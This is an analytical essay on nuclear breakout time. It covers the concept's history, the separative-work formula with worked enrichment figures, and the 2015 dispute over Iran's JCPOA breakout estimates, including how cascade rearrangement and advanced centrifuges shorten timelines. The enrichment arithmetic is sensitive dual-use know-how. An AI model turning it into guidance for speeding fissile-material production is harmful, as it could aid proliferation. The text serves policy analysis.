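# Breakout time as a nonproliferation metric: its calculation, the dispute over its worth, and its use for AI compute controls

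## What breakout time means and how one year became the target

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one nuclear weapon once it had decided to do so. Fissile material is the uranium or plutonium that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and it is usually the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. Governments and analysts use breakout time to judge how much time there would be to react if a country turned a civilian nuclear programme to weapons. The measure became widely known during the 2013 to 2015 negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, in which the United States sought a breakout time of one year. The negotiations led to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), an agreement between Iran and China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some writers on AI governance have since borrowed the idea for controls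 on AI compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models.

### From uranium to a weapon

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The rest is almost entirely uranium-238, a slightly heavier isotope that cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually with gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders filled with uranium hexafluoride gas. The spin drives the heavier molecules towards the wall, so the gas nearer the axis becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. Because a single centrifuge enriches the gas very little, operators connect large numbers of them in cascades, in which each stage passes its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back.

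Power reactors commonly run on uranium with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched above 20 percent, and weapons-grade uranium contains about 90 percent. *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, a Defense One article by a former coordinator at the US National Nuclear Security Administration, points out that the same equipment can reach 5 percent or 90 percent, depending on how its owner runs it. Enrichment causes so much trouble for nonproliferation policy because a plant that a state operates lawfully, under inspection, to make reactor fuel could also make the uranium for a bomb's core.

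The conventional figure for one weapon's worth of material is the "significant quantity" set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The IAEA defines it as the approximate amount of material for which it cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. This is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, including an allowance for manufacturing losses. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued for cutting these values by a factor of about eight, which would shorten every breakout time. His paper *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) estimated that a 20-kiloton weapon would need 16 kg of highly enriched uranium if the country had low technical skill and 5 kg if it had high skill. The Arms Control Association's *The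 Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) argued instead that Iran, which had never built or tested a weapon, would probably need the full significant quantity or more.

Breakout time excludes weaponisation, the work of turning enriched uranium into a usable weapon. A state with 25 kg of uranium-235 in the form of gas must still convert the gas to a powder and then to metal, shape the metal into a core, build the explosives and electronics that set off the chain reaction, and fit the whole into a missile warhead or some other means of delivery. John Kerry, then US Secretary of State, told a Senate committee in April 2014 that breakout was "just having one bomb's worth, conceivably, of material", with no warhead, delivery system or test capacity (Iran Watch's transcript, *Secretary of State John Kerry's Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*,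 2014).

Weaponisation would add an uncertain amount of time. Former US officials cited by the Arms Control Association put it at about a year. The association also cited a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020, which estimated that Iran would need six months to produce the material but about two years to build a bomb. IAEA planners allow only seven to ten days to turn highly enriched uranium metal into finished weapon components, but they assume that the state has already built its workshops, practised with substitute metals, and made and tested every non-nuclear part. Cochran calculated that Los Alamos, the American wartime weapons laboratory, made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, which suggests that the IAEA figure is realistic for a state so well prepared. Disagreements over how close a country is to a bomb, rather than to a bomb's worth of material,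 are therefore mostly about how much of this preparation it has already done.

### Breakout, sneak-out and creep-out

In the strict sense, breakout means that a state openly stops observing its commitments and uses its known plants and stocks to make weapons-grade material as fast as it can. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, noted that inspections cannot keep a state from accumulating fissionable material in a civilian programme and then withdrawing from safeguards to make weapons with it.

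Sneak-out means producing the material at secret sites. Governments began to take it seriously after the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large covert weapons programme, partly near the research activities that the IAEA was inspecting. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* notes that US intelligence agencies thought Iran would be more likely to build a bomb through undeclared facilities than through its declared ones. The published breakout figures do not describe sneak-out, because they assume that the state uses all its available machines and material. A state that relied on secret sites alone would need much longer, according to the former official in Defense One, though other governments might also take much longer to notice.

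Creep-out is even slower. The state commits a series of small violations, such as running a few extra centrifuges or keeping a slightly larger stockpile, none of which provokes a response by itself. Each step shortens breakout time, and the state may end up close to a bomb without visibly dashing for one.

### Timely warning

The idea of judging nuclear controls by the warning time they provide is almost as old as the bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, rested partly on the hope that operators could make civilian plutonium unsuitable for weapons. A government that wanted a bomb would then have had to build large new plants first, giving others about two to three years of warning. But plutonium from power reactors turned out to be usable in explosives.

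In a 1976 essay, which Zarate and Sokolski (2009) reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics*, the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that the export rules of the day had a loophole. Inspectors looked for diversion, the removal of material from peaceful use. Yet countries could separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, store it openly under inspection, and so come "within hours of a bomb without plainly violating their agreement". Inspectors would have nothing to report until the last moment. Wohlstetter estimated that turning separated plutonium compounds into metal need take no more than a week, in a facility costing about $1.4 million. By this reckoning, a non-weapon state could legally be closer to a plutonium bomb than the United States was in the spring of 1947, when its few weapons were in crates and it had no trained teams to assemble them.

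Wohlstetter concluded that controls had to do more than detect a broken promise; they had to reveal a government's approach to a bomb "in time for other governments to do something about it". Even perfect accounting could not give that much warning if the material was only days or weeks from use in a weapon, so he argued that exporters should keep such material, and the plants that made it, out of non-weapon states.

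Two years later, the U.S. Congress put a version of this into law in the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*. The act restricted the reprocessing of American-supplied reactor fuel abroad, in which plutonium is chemically separated from the fuel. Before approving reprocessing in a new plant, or the transfer of more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium to a non-weapon state, the Secretary of Energy had to judge that the step would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. The Secretary had to give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would receive "timely warning" of a diversion, long before the country could turn the material into an explosive device. Senator John Glenn, a principal sponsor, said no part of the bill was more significant for preventing proliferation than this requirement.

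A dispute soon arose over what kind of judgement the standard required. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard*, recounts that Leonard Weiss, who had worked on the law for Glenn, read it as an essentially technical test of whether warning would come before conversion to a weapon could be completed. The Reagan administration combined technical factors with political and trade indicators, and found that a 30-year agreement with Japan, which it sent to Congress in 1987, met the standard. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, objected that nobody could promise timely warning thirty years ahead. A Senate resolution to block the agreement failed by 53 votes to 30. Greenberg, who regards the episode as a dismantling of the law, has the stronger textual argument, since "foremost consideration" would mean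 little if timely warning were only another name for general trust in the buyer.

The IAEA set itself the narrower task of timely detection. In 1977 its advisory group on safeguards proposed numerical goals for how soon inspectors should discover that a significant quantity had gone missing. The group based them on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a given material into metal bomb components. The goals are guidelines for planning inspections, and they may be longer where the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities. The conversion times below come from the IAEA, and the detection goals come from Cochran's 2005 list.

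| Material at the start | Estimated conversion time | Goal for detecting diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Unirradiated compounds of these, including fresh mixed-oxide fuel | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 percent uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

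For the most dangerous materials, the detection goal is longer than the conversion time, so a state that met every assumption in the table could finish its components before inspectors were due to notice. Cochran found this puzzling and added that even a month would be too short for diplomatic pressure to work. For metal, the conversion time was too short even for the agency's staff to report to its governing board and the board to report to the UN Security Council. The one-year goal in the last row is different from the one-year target for Iran. The goal is how soon inspectors should discover that low-enriched uranium is missing, while the target was how long Iran should need to produce weapons-grade uranium.

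Breakout time is a related idea but measures less than the 1978 standard did. Congress asked for a comparison of when a warning would arrive and when an explosive device would be complete. Breakout time is a single duration that starts when the state decides to break out, whether or not anyone has noticed, and ends when it has enough material for a device, even if it hasn't built one.

### How the year entered the Iran talks

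Wohlstetter proposed denying non-weapon states the dangerous plants. By 2013 that had become hard to do in Iran, which already had thousands of centrifuges and the skill to build more. According to the Arms Control Association, the negotiators aimed to make breakout harder and less attractive rather than impossible. Iran could keep an enrichment programme if it was small enough to make breakout slow.

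Before the interim agreement of November 2013, the Joint Plan of Action, the usual estimate of Iran's breakout time was two to three months. Iran was then running more than 10,000 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges and held about 200 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 20 percent, nearly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. That stock mattered because enriching uranium to 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Under the interim agreement, Iran stopped enriching to that level and began to dilute or convert the stock. In *Negotiations On Iran's Nuclear Program*, his February 2014 testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Albright said these steps had lengthened the breakout time.

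The first public American numbers for a final deal were lower than a year. On 8 April 2014 Robert Menendez, the committee's chairman, asked Kerry about a press report that the six powers might settle for a breakout time of six to twelve months. Menendez thought this was far too little in return for giving up sanctions. Kerry replied that breakout time was then about two months and that six to twelve months would be "significantly more", but he declined to say that the administration would accept it.

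At some point the range became a fixed target. The former official in Defense One wrote that American negotiators had guidance to seek a breakout time of a full year, lasting at least ten years. The same account puts the starting point at "on the order of weeks", somewhat shorter than Kerry's two months. Such estimates vary with assumptions about how fast Iran could rearrange its machines and how many would break. By early March 2015 the President was stating both parts of the target in public. DW's *Obama urges Iran to freeze nuclear program* (2015) reported on 3 March that Barack Obama wanted Iran to hold its programme back for at least a decade. In the interview behind that report, excerpted in Iran Watch's *President Obama Comments on Iran Nuclear Talks in Reuters Interview (Excerpts)*, he asked for "double-digit years".

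Obama's wording in that interview differed from Kerry's. The President wanted a year or more to pass between "us seeing them try" to acquire a weapon and Iran actually having one. That interval equals the breakout time, minus any delay before other governments notice, plus whatever time weaponisation still requires. Obama went on to call it a "one-year breakout capacity", but it equals the breakout time only if the delay and the extra time are the same length.

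### The limits that produced the year

Breakout time depends mainly on how many centrifuges a state has, how good they are, how much uranium it has already enriched, and to what level. The JCPOA, concluded in Vienna on 14 July 2015, limited all four. The earlier figures in the table come from Defense One, and the limits come from the Arms Control Association.

| | Before the JCPOA | Limit under the JCPOA | Duration |
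|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | 19,000, of several types | 5,060 enriching, all IR-1 | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | Up to nearly 20 percent | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Enriched uranium stock | 12,000 kg | Equivalent of 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at 3.67 percent | 15 years |

Iran could keep 6,104 IR-1 centrifuges installed, 5,060 of them enriching uranium. The limit on its enriched uranium stock accounted for much of the breakout time. The 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride it allowed contains about 203 kg of uranium. At 3.67 percent enrichment, about 7 kg of that is uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. Iran would therefore have had to start mostly from natural uranium, using its slowest centrifuges.

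Plutonium mattered less to the calculation because Iran had no plant for separating it from spent fuel and had not finished the Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium. The JCPOA also required Iran to redesign that reactor to yield less than a kilogram of weapons-usable plutonium a year, send its spent fuel abroad, and forgo reprocessing for 15 years.

Officials did not always give the same figure for how long the deal would keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more. The Obama administration usually claimed about twelve months of breakout time for the first decade, which matches the ten-year limit on centrifuges. Wilner and Hoffman, in *Obama warns of 'zero' breakout time without nuclear deal*, once quoted the President as saying that the deal was buying "13, 14, 15 years" of at least a year. The longer figure relied on further limits on advanced centrifuges in years 11 to 13.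 Dan Coats, Director of National Intelligence under Donald Trump, gave an estimate similar to the twelve-month one in January 2019, after the United States had left the agreement but while Iran was still keeping to its limits.

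## How breakout time is calculated

An analyst estimates breakout time by working out how much enrichment a state must do to make one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium, dividing that by how much its centrifuges can do in a year, and adding any time the operators need to prepare the machines. The two sides in the 2015 argument over Iran disagreed about the inputs to this calculation: the size of the bomb, the uranium Iran would start from, and the number and quality of its machines. Neither disputed the formula for the amount of enrichment, which comes from the physics of isotope separation.

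### The material and the feedstock

A significant quantity contains 25 kg of uranium-235, which equals 25 ÷ 0.9, or 27.8 kg, of weapons-grade uranium. Some analysts use less. Albright and Burkhard, in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, count 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which contains only 22.5 kg of uranium-235. Misztal and Ruhe (2022), in *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0*, a brief for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, take 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium as the minimum for a weapon. Because the enrichment work from the same feedstock is proportional to the amount of product, a target of 25 kg shortens the estimate by a tenth, and a target of 20 kg by more than a quarter.

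Enrichment splits the feedstock, the uranium that goes into the centrifuges, into a product richer in uranium-235 and a poorer waste stream called tails. The tails always contain some uranium-235, and the operators can decide how much. If they leave less, they need less feed but more enrichment work for the same amount of product. A state in a hurry, with plenty of feed, would leave more uranium-235 in the tails than a commercial plant would.

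### The formula for separative work

The unit of enrichment effort is the separative work unit (SWU). For any enrichment task the number of SWU is

SWU = P·V(xp) + T·V(xt) − F·V(xf)

where P is the mass of the product, T the mass of the tails and F the mass of the feed, all in kilograms of uranium. The terms xp, xt and xf are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, tails and feed. V is the "value function",

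V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

in which x is a fraction of uranium-235 and ln is the natural logarithm. V has no units, so separative work comes out in kilograms. It is zero for a half-and-half mixture of the two isotopes and rises towards either extreme, which means that splitting a mixture into a richer part and a poorer part always increases the total.

Glaser (2008) explains in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* that a machine's separative power should, by definition, not depend on the material it is processing, and that this requirement determines the function V. Analysts can therefore give a centrifuge a single rating in SWU per year and use it whether the machine is making reactor fuel or bomb material.

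Enrichment conserves both total uranium and uranium-235, so F = P + T and F·xf = P·xp + T·xt, where F, P and T are the masses of feed, product and tails, and xf, xp and xt are their uranium-235 fractions. Eliminating T gives the feed required, F = P(xp − xt)/(xf − xt).

Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235. If the operators leave 0.35 percent in the waste, or tails, they need about 6,900 kg of feed to make 27.8 kg at 90 percent, which leaves about 6,870 kg of tails. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.612 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each mass by its value, then subtracting the feed term from the sum of the product and tails terms, gives 49 + 38,557 − 33,587, or about 5,020 SWU. The table repeats the calculation for two richer feedstocks. Its last column assumes a plant that runs without interruption at 5,060 SWU a year.

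| Feedstock | Uranium-235 left in the waste | Feed needed | Separative work | Time at 5,060 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 0.35% | 6,900 kg | 5,020 SWU | 11.9 months |
| 3.67% enriched | 0.7% | 835 kg | 1,460 SWU | 3.5 months |
| 60% enriched | 20% | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 4.5 days |

The waste assumption differs from row to row because the feedstocks differ in value. Operators starting from 3.67 percent material might strip the waste down to the level of natural uranium, while those starting from 60 percent can leave the waste at 20 percent and enrich it further later.

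The result depends on the assumed enrichment of the waste. With 3.67 percent feed and 1.5 percent waste, the work falls from 1,460 to about 1,100 SWU, but the feed required rises from 835 to about 1,130 kg. A spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin, published by the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, does the same calculation for any feed and waste enrichment. With 0.4 percent waste, it gives 170.42 SWU per kilogram of 90 percent product from natural uranium, or about 4,730 SWU for one significant quantity. This is 6 percent less than the 5,020 in the table, entirely because of the different waste assumption.

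### Enriched uranium as stored work

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 percent comes at the beginning, when most of the uranium-238 is removed. Natural uranium contains about 140 kg of uranium-238 for each kilogram of uranium-235. At 3.67 percent enrichment the figure is 26 kg, and at 60 percent it is about two-thirds of a kilogram. Glaser analysed a four-step plant, apparently a Pakistani design for Libya, and found that enriching natural uranium to 3.5 percent took 68 percent of the separative work. The step to 20 percent enrichment took 23 percent of the work, the step to 60 percent took 7 percent, and the step to 90 percent took about 2 percent.

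A stock of enriched uranium therefore represents separative work already done. Kemp (2013), in *Setting a Goal for Iran Talks*, called this "stored" separative work and noted that negotiators could allow more centrifuges in exchange for a smaller stockpile, or the reverse, and keep the same breakout time. With 0.35 percent uranium-235 in the waste, the formula above gives about 4.2 SWU for a kilogram of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent and about 35 SWU for a kilogram enriched to 19.75 percent. In October 2013, when Kemp wrote, Iran had 5,576 kg of uranium enriched to around 3.5 percent. That stock held some 22,000 SWU, more than two and a half years of output from the centrifuges then running at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant.

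Producing the 203 kg of enriched uranium that the JCPOA let Iran keep takes about 860 SWU, or roughly two months of work for the centrifuges Iran could operate under the agreement.

The stock of low-enriched uranium also has a threshold effect on breakout time. Albright and Burkhard estimate that a state with about 1,250 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.5 percent, or 900 kg at 4.5 percent, can make enough material for one bomb without using any natural uranium. It can then skip the slowest enrichment step and use all its centrifuges for the later ones. News reports of a "key threshold" of about 1,000 kg refer to this point.

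### From work to months

Dividing the enrichment work required by the centrifuges' combined annual output gives the time needed. Iran's 5,060 permitted IR-1 centrifuges would do 5,060 SWU a year if each did 1 SWU. Producing one significant quantity from natural uranium takes 5,020 SWU, so they would need 11.9 months. This is the usual short explanation of the one-year figure, though the close match is partly luck.

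This calculation leaves out the permitted stock of enriched uranium, which already represents 860 SWU of work. Subtracting that leaves 4,160 SWU, which 5,060 machines would finish in 9.9 months. Iran would also have brought spare centrifuges out of storage. If it had added two cascades of IR-1s (about 340 machines) each month, the time would have fallen to about eight months. But the formula assumes an ideal cascade, in which operators never mix uranium of different enrichment levels, no machines break, and every stage has exactly the right number of machines. Iran's cascades were far from ideal, so breakout would have taken longer than the formula predicts.

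Albright and Burkhard built a calculator that corrects the ideal formula with computer simulations from the University of Virginia and operating data from Iran. For January 2016, when Iran had 5,060 machines running and its full permitted stock, they calculated a breakout time of 12.4 months, assuming Iran would reinstall only IR-1s. The ideal formula gives about eight months for nearly the same case, so correcting for real cascades lengthens the estimate by about half. They warn that simple ideal-cascade calculations seriously underestimate breakout times for small, less advanced programmes like Iran's.

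*Coming Up Short*, a blog post on Iranian breakout scenarios, reaches a similar figure with a cruder month-by-month model. It starts with an enrichment capacity of 5,000 SWU a year and 300 kg of 3.67 percent uranium, and adds two cascades a month. By the end of the seventh month, Iran has the 1,000 kg of 3.67 percent material it needs, and enriching that to 90 percent takes just under two more months. The author attributes the gap between these nine months and the official estimate of one year, "with some hand-waving", to the time needed to rearrange cascades. The model also treats the 300 kg as uranium, although the limit was on uranium hexafluoride, and correcting this adds about three weeks.

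### Rearranging the machines

A plant that makes reactor fuel arranges its centrifuges in cascades that enrich uranium to 3 to 5 percent. To reach 90 percent, the operators can either pass the uranium through the same cascades several times, a method called batch recycling, or connect cascades in series so that the waste from a later one feeds an earlier one. Batch recycling needs no new piping. In Glaser's simulations, cascades settled into steady production at the new level within one to four days.

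Batch recycling is also very wasteful if the state starts from natural uranium. By Glaser's figures, it takes 387 SWU for each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, against 165 SWU with connected cascades. To make 27.8 kg, a plant doing 5,060 SWU a year would need more than two years with batch recycling and about eleven months with connected cascades. Glaser thought it implausible that the delay for re-piping could cancel this advantage, even if it lasted several months.

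With a large stock of 3.5 percent uranium, batch recycling instead takes less work than connected cascades, 45 SWU per kilogram compared with 54. But it uses nearly three times as much feed, about 2,500 kg of uranium for one significant quantity. The JCPOA left Iran with less than a tenth of that. The stock limit therefore took away stored work and also ruled out batch recycling, the quick method that needs no re-piping.

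Estimates of the changeover time have ranged from a day to half a year. An apparently quasi-official Iranian study put it at a minimum of six months. Albright and Stricker replied in *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon* that the changeover would take weeks, and that Iranian nuclear officials had talked of reconnecting cascades in about a day. Misztal and Ruhe allow two weeks, plus three weeks to bring machines out of storage and reinstall them. The changeover is a small part of the total when most of the work starts from natural uranium. In their estimate for a restored Iran deal, making 3.67 percent material takes 15 of the 26 weeks, and enriching it from there to 90 percent takes about six. They report the total as 6.5 months, apparently by counting four weeks to a month, but 26 weeks is six months.

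Several choices lengthened the Iranian study's overall estimate, which was at least 18 months for the uranium alone. The study counted only the roughly 9,000 centrifuges that were enriching at the time and left out 9,000 more that were installed but idle. It ignored Iran's stock of enriched uranium. It also counted inefficiency twice, first by reducing the centrifuges' output and then by raising the work required from 6,000 to 10,000 SWU. Albright and Stricker kept the study's figures for centrifuge output, corrected the rest, and got two to three months.

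### Why estimates of the 2015 deal differed

Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimated in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (March 2015) that the deal being negotiated would give a breakout time of seven to nine months, instead of the official one year. In June 2015 Alan Kuperman, a nonproliferation scholar at the University of Texas, argued in a New York Times article, *The Iran Deal's Fatal Flaw*, that the true figure was about three months, and called the official number false on "basic science and math".

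The table below shows how much each disputed assumption can change the calculated breakout time. Each row changes one input to the earlier simple calculation, which assumes 27.8 kg of product, natural uranium feed, 0.35 percent uranium-235 in the waste, 5,060 machines each producing 1 SWU a year, and no losses or delays.

| Change to the simple sum | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| None | 11.9 months |
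| Add the permitted 300 kg of hexafluoride at 3.67% | 9.9 months |
| 6,500 machines instead of 5,060 | 9.3 months |
| Each machine does 0.66 SWU a year | 18.0 months |
| Each machine does 0.79 SWU a year | 15.1 months |
| Each machine does 1.3 SWU a year | 9.2 months |
| The bomb needs 13 kg of weapons-grade uranium | 5.6 months |
| Iran turns 37 kg of near-20% uranium back into gas | 8.8 months |
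| Iran reinstalls 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges after three months | 8.2 months |

Heinonen's March estimate differed from the official one mainly because it assumed more machines. Press reports at the time said that Iran would keep about 6,500. Dividing 5,000 SWU by 6,500 gives the nine months that Heinonen found for natural uranium, and he estimated seven to eight months if Iran also kept 500 kg of enriched hexafluoride. The April framework set the number of machines at 5,060 and the stock at 300 kg, which removed most of the gap. Heinonen had also asked what parameters Washington was using, a fair question because outsiders could not otherwise tell why its estimate was longer than theirs.

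#### How much work each machine did

In June, the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, by Heinonen and Simon Henderson, reported that American officials assumed an IR-1 produced 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, while Iranian officials assumed 0.66. But Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had said in August 2014 that the machines yielded "less than 2 SWUs" in practice. Heinonen and Henderson took Salehi to be counting kilograms of hexafluoride, which is about two-thirds uranium by weight. They therefore converted his figure to 1.3 SWU and concluded that the breakout time could be seven or eight months.

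That reading is weak because they used "less than 2", which is a ceiling, as an estimate. Production data suggested a lower figure. Heinonen himself had given a range of 0.75 to 1 SWU in March. *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons programmes, derived an average of 0.79 from production at Natanz.

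Richard Nephew, who had worked on the American fact sheet for the 2013 interim deal, defended the official assumption of one SWU a year per machine in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*. He thought it unlikely that Iran had run its machines below capacity to make inspectors underrate them, because Iran had wanted to build up a large stock of enriched uranium quickly and present the world with a fait accompli. The assumption also fitted Iran's eight years of operating experience.

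The worry had some basis. Glaser's model gives 2.5 SWU a year for a machine of this type, and at that rate breakout with 5,060 of them would take less than five months. The one-year breakout time depended on Iran's IR-1s continuing to perform at well under half the design's theoretical capacity. Heinonen and Henderson therefore wanted the deal to cap total capacity at 5,000 SWU a year as well as the number of machines. The final agreement went some way towards this. Iran and the IAEA were to agree on a method for measuring centrifuge performance, so that a significantly better IR-1 would exceed the cap.

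*In U.S. Labs, a Race to Stop Iran* (Sanger and Broad, 2015), a New York Times report, describes a secret replica of Iran's nuclear facilities that the American government could use in addition to Iran's production record. The replica, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, included centrifuges that Libya had surrendered more than a decade earlier and others built since. During the talks, Energy Department scientists used it to estimate how fast Iran could race for a weapon under different scenarios, and told Obama that these were the "best reasonable" estimates. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz said in a department statement on the April framework that the government was "very confident in the technical underpinnings".

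Libya's centrifuges and Iran's IR-1 came from the same Pakistani design, the P-1, so tests on one reveal a good deal about the other. But Lewis, in *On Spinning Libyan Centrifuges*, judged that the United States had received a large collection of parts but probably only about 20 complete machines. The design was also hard to run, even for experts. Lewis cited a press account in which one expert said that testers in Britain had "failed hopelessly" to run some of the machines. Testing a few machines can show what a good IR-1 is capable of, but not how often thousands of them will fail in an Iranian plant, for which the production record is the better guide. The United States is still investing in this kind of knowledge. The NNSA (2026) has begun building another testbed at Oak Ridge, for monitoring foreign production of weapons-grade uranium, and expects to finish it in 2028.

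#### How much uranium the bomb needed

Kuperman explained his calculation in a follow-up article, the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*. He accepted that the official assumptions would give a breakout time of one year. He then cut it to six months by assuming a smaller bomb, to four by assuming Iran would convert solid uranium back into gas, and to three by assuming it would reinstall spare centrifuges.

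Assuming a smaller bomb accounts for most of the reduction in breakout time. Kuperman relied on a 1995 study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, which estimated that a country with low technical skill would need 13 kg of weapons-grade uranium for a Hiroshima-scale explosion. The official calculation seemed to assume about 27 kg. With 13 kg, the simple calculation falls to 5.6 months. If Iran also uses its permitted stock, it falls to 3.5 months, because the enrichment work already done on that stock is a much larger share of the total needed. Kuperman's halving of the breakout time to account for the smaller bomb was, if anything, too small a reduction.

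Graham Allison and Gary Samore replied in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw* that an expert bomb-maker might succeed with less than the standard amount, but that a first bomb would need more. Nephew thought the argument about quantity was Kuperman's best, but similarly replied that a government that had risked war for one bomb would want to be certain it worked and would not economise on uranium. Kuperman answered that neither the IAEA nor anyone else had ever called a significant quantity the minimum for a weapon.

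Kuperman is right about the definition, but 13 kg is too low for this calculation because it covers only the material in the finished weapon. The significant quantity also includes what a state would lose in processing. The Wisconsin Project assumes that the finished core contains 16 kg, as in the device that Iraq was trying to perfect in the 1980s, and that 20 percent is lost in processing, so the plant must make 20 kg. With the same loss, the plant would have to make about 16 kg to end up with Kuperman's 13 kg, which would take seven months instead of 5.6.

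The Wisconsin Project nevertheless arrives at exactly one year for 5,060 machines. It assumes less uranium than the official estimate does, so it needs only about 4,000 SWU, but it also assumes that each machine produces less, at 0.79 SWU a year, and the two differences cancel. Agreement between two breakout estimates is therefore poor evidence that either has the right inputs.

A smaller bomb would shorten Iran's breakout time both before and after the deal. Assuming one therefore does little to show how much the deal improved matters, which was the subject of Kuperman's larger claim.

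#### Solid uranium

Iran also had enriched uranium in solid form, and chemists could turn much of it back into hexafluoride within weeks. The uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent was the dangerous part. Albright (2015), in *Evaluating Key Components of a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, told the Senate that Iran would have about 230 kg of it at the end of June: 45 kg as oxide powder, 135 kg in scrap, waste or partly processed material, and 50 kg in fuel for a research reactor in Tehran.

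Kuperman quoted an estimate by Albright and a colleague that reconverting only 16 percent of this stock would cut breakout time from twelve months to about eight. The stored-work calculation supports an effect of roughly this size. Sixteen percent of 230 kg is about 37 kg. At 35 SWU per kilogram, that is about 1,300 SWU, or three months of work for 5,060 machines.

The arithmetic was sound, and the dispute was about what the deal would say. Nephew argued that the 300 kg limit had to cover solids as well as gas, because the American fact sheet gave the stock to be reduced as 10,000 kg. Iran had never had that much enriched gas, so the figure could only be right if it included oxide. Allison and Samore cited Moniz in support of the same reading. Kuperman pointed out that Iran was insisting on keeping its near-20 percent uranium for the research reactor.

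The final text, which appeared a week after Kuperman's second article, mostly confirmed Nephew's account. The limit applied to uranium in any chemical form, including scrap and waste. It exempted finished reactor fuel, but Iran agreed not to build or run a plant for turning fuel back into gas for 15 years. This removed the step that had lowered Kuperman's estimate of breakout time from six months to four.

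#### Machines in storage

The deal let Iran keep some 13,000 to 14,000 surplus centrifuges in storage under IAEA seal. Kuperman thought it "laughable" to assume that Iran would leave them there during a rush to build a bomb. Nephew agreed, but the two disagreed about how fast Iran could install them. Nephew noted that Iran had installed just over 5,000 centrifuges in the year from November 2011 and another 6,000 the year after, an average of about 460 a month. Hurrying would not help much, because badly balanced centrifuges break.

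Nephew also opposed Kuperman's remedy, which was to make Iran destroy or export the spares. He argued that Iran would then have demanded a factory to replace worn-out machines, and that a legitimate production line would have made it harder for intelligence analysts to spot a secret one.

At such a pace, reinstalled IR-1s would have made only a moderate difference. But about 1,000 of the stored machines were IR-2ms, a second-generation centrifuge that does several times as much work as an IR-1. Kemp put its output at 4.7 SWU a year, and Albright and Burkhard at about 3.6. Even at the lower figure, the IR-2ms would have added 70 percent to Iran's permitted capacity. Albright and Burkhard assumed that Iran could reinstall them in six cascades within three months while also adding IR-1s. That assumption reduced their estimate for January 2016 from 12.4 months to seven or eight.

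They report that senior Energy Department officials told one of them, more than once, that the official one-year estimate assumed Iran would not use the IR-2ms. If so, the government had not ignored all the spare machines, as Kuperman supposed, but it had left out the ones that mattered most. This is the best-supported objection to the twelve-month figure because it doesn't assume an unusually small bomb or a breach of the stock limit before the dash begins. Iran did redeploy a cascade of IR-2ms early on when it began to exceed the JCPOA's limits in 2019. The figure of seven to eight months is meant as a realistic minimum rather than a forecast, and it was still about three times as long as the two to three months before the deal.

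Better machines and faster installation can outweigh even the strictest limits on stock. *Coming Up Short* reran the model with six new cascades a month, the rate the IAEA observed in 2025, and about 6 SWU a year per machine. Breakout time under the JCPOA's original limits fell to four or five months. Removing every installed centrifuge and all the enriched uranium added only about two months if Iran had enough new machines ready to install.

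## The case for a one-year breakout time

*Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran* (Einhorn, 2014) gives the most complete account of why a long breakout time would be worth having. Robert Einhorn, who had worked on Iran policy at the State Department, thought it was too late to take away Iran's ability to make a bomb, because Iran could rebuild its plants even if it dismantled them and exported all its uranium. But American intelligence agencies believed Iran had not yet decided to build a bomb, and other governments could still influence that decision. An agreement could deter Iran's leaders from doing so if they expected other governments to detect an attempt early and to have the time and will to stop it.

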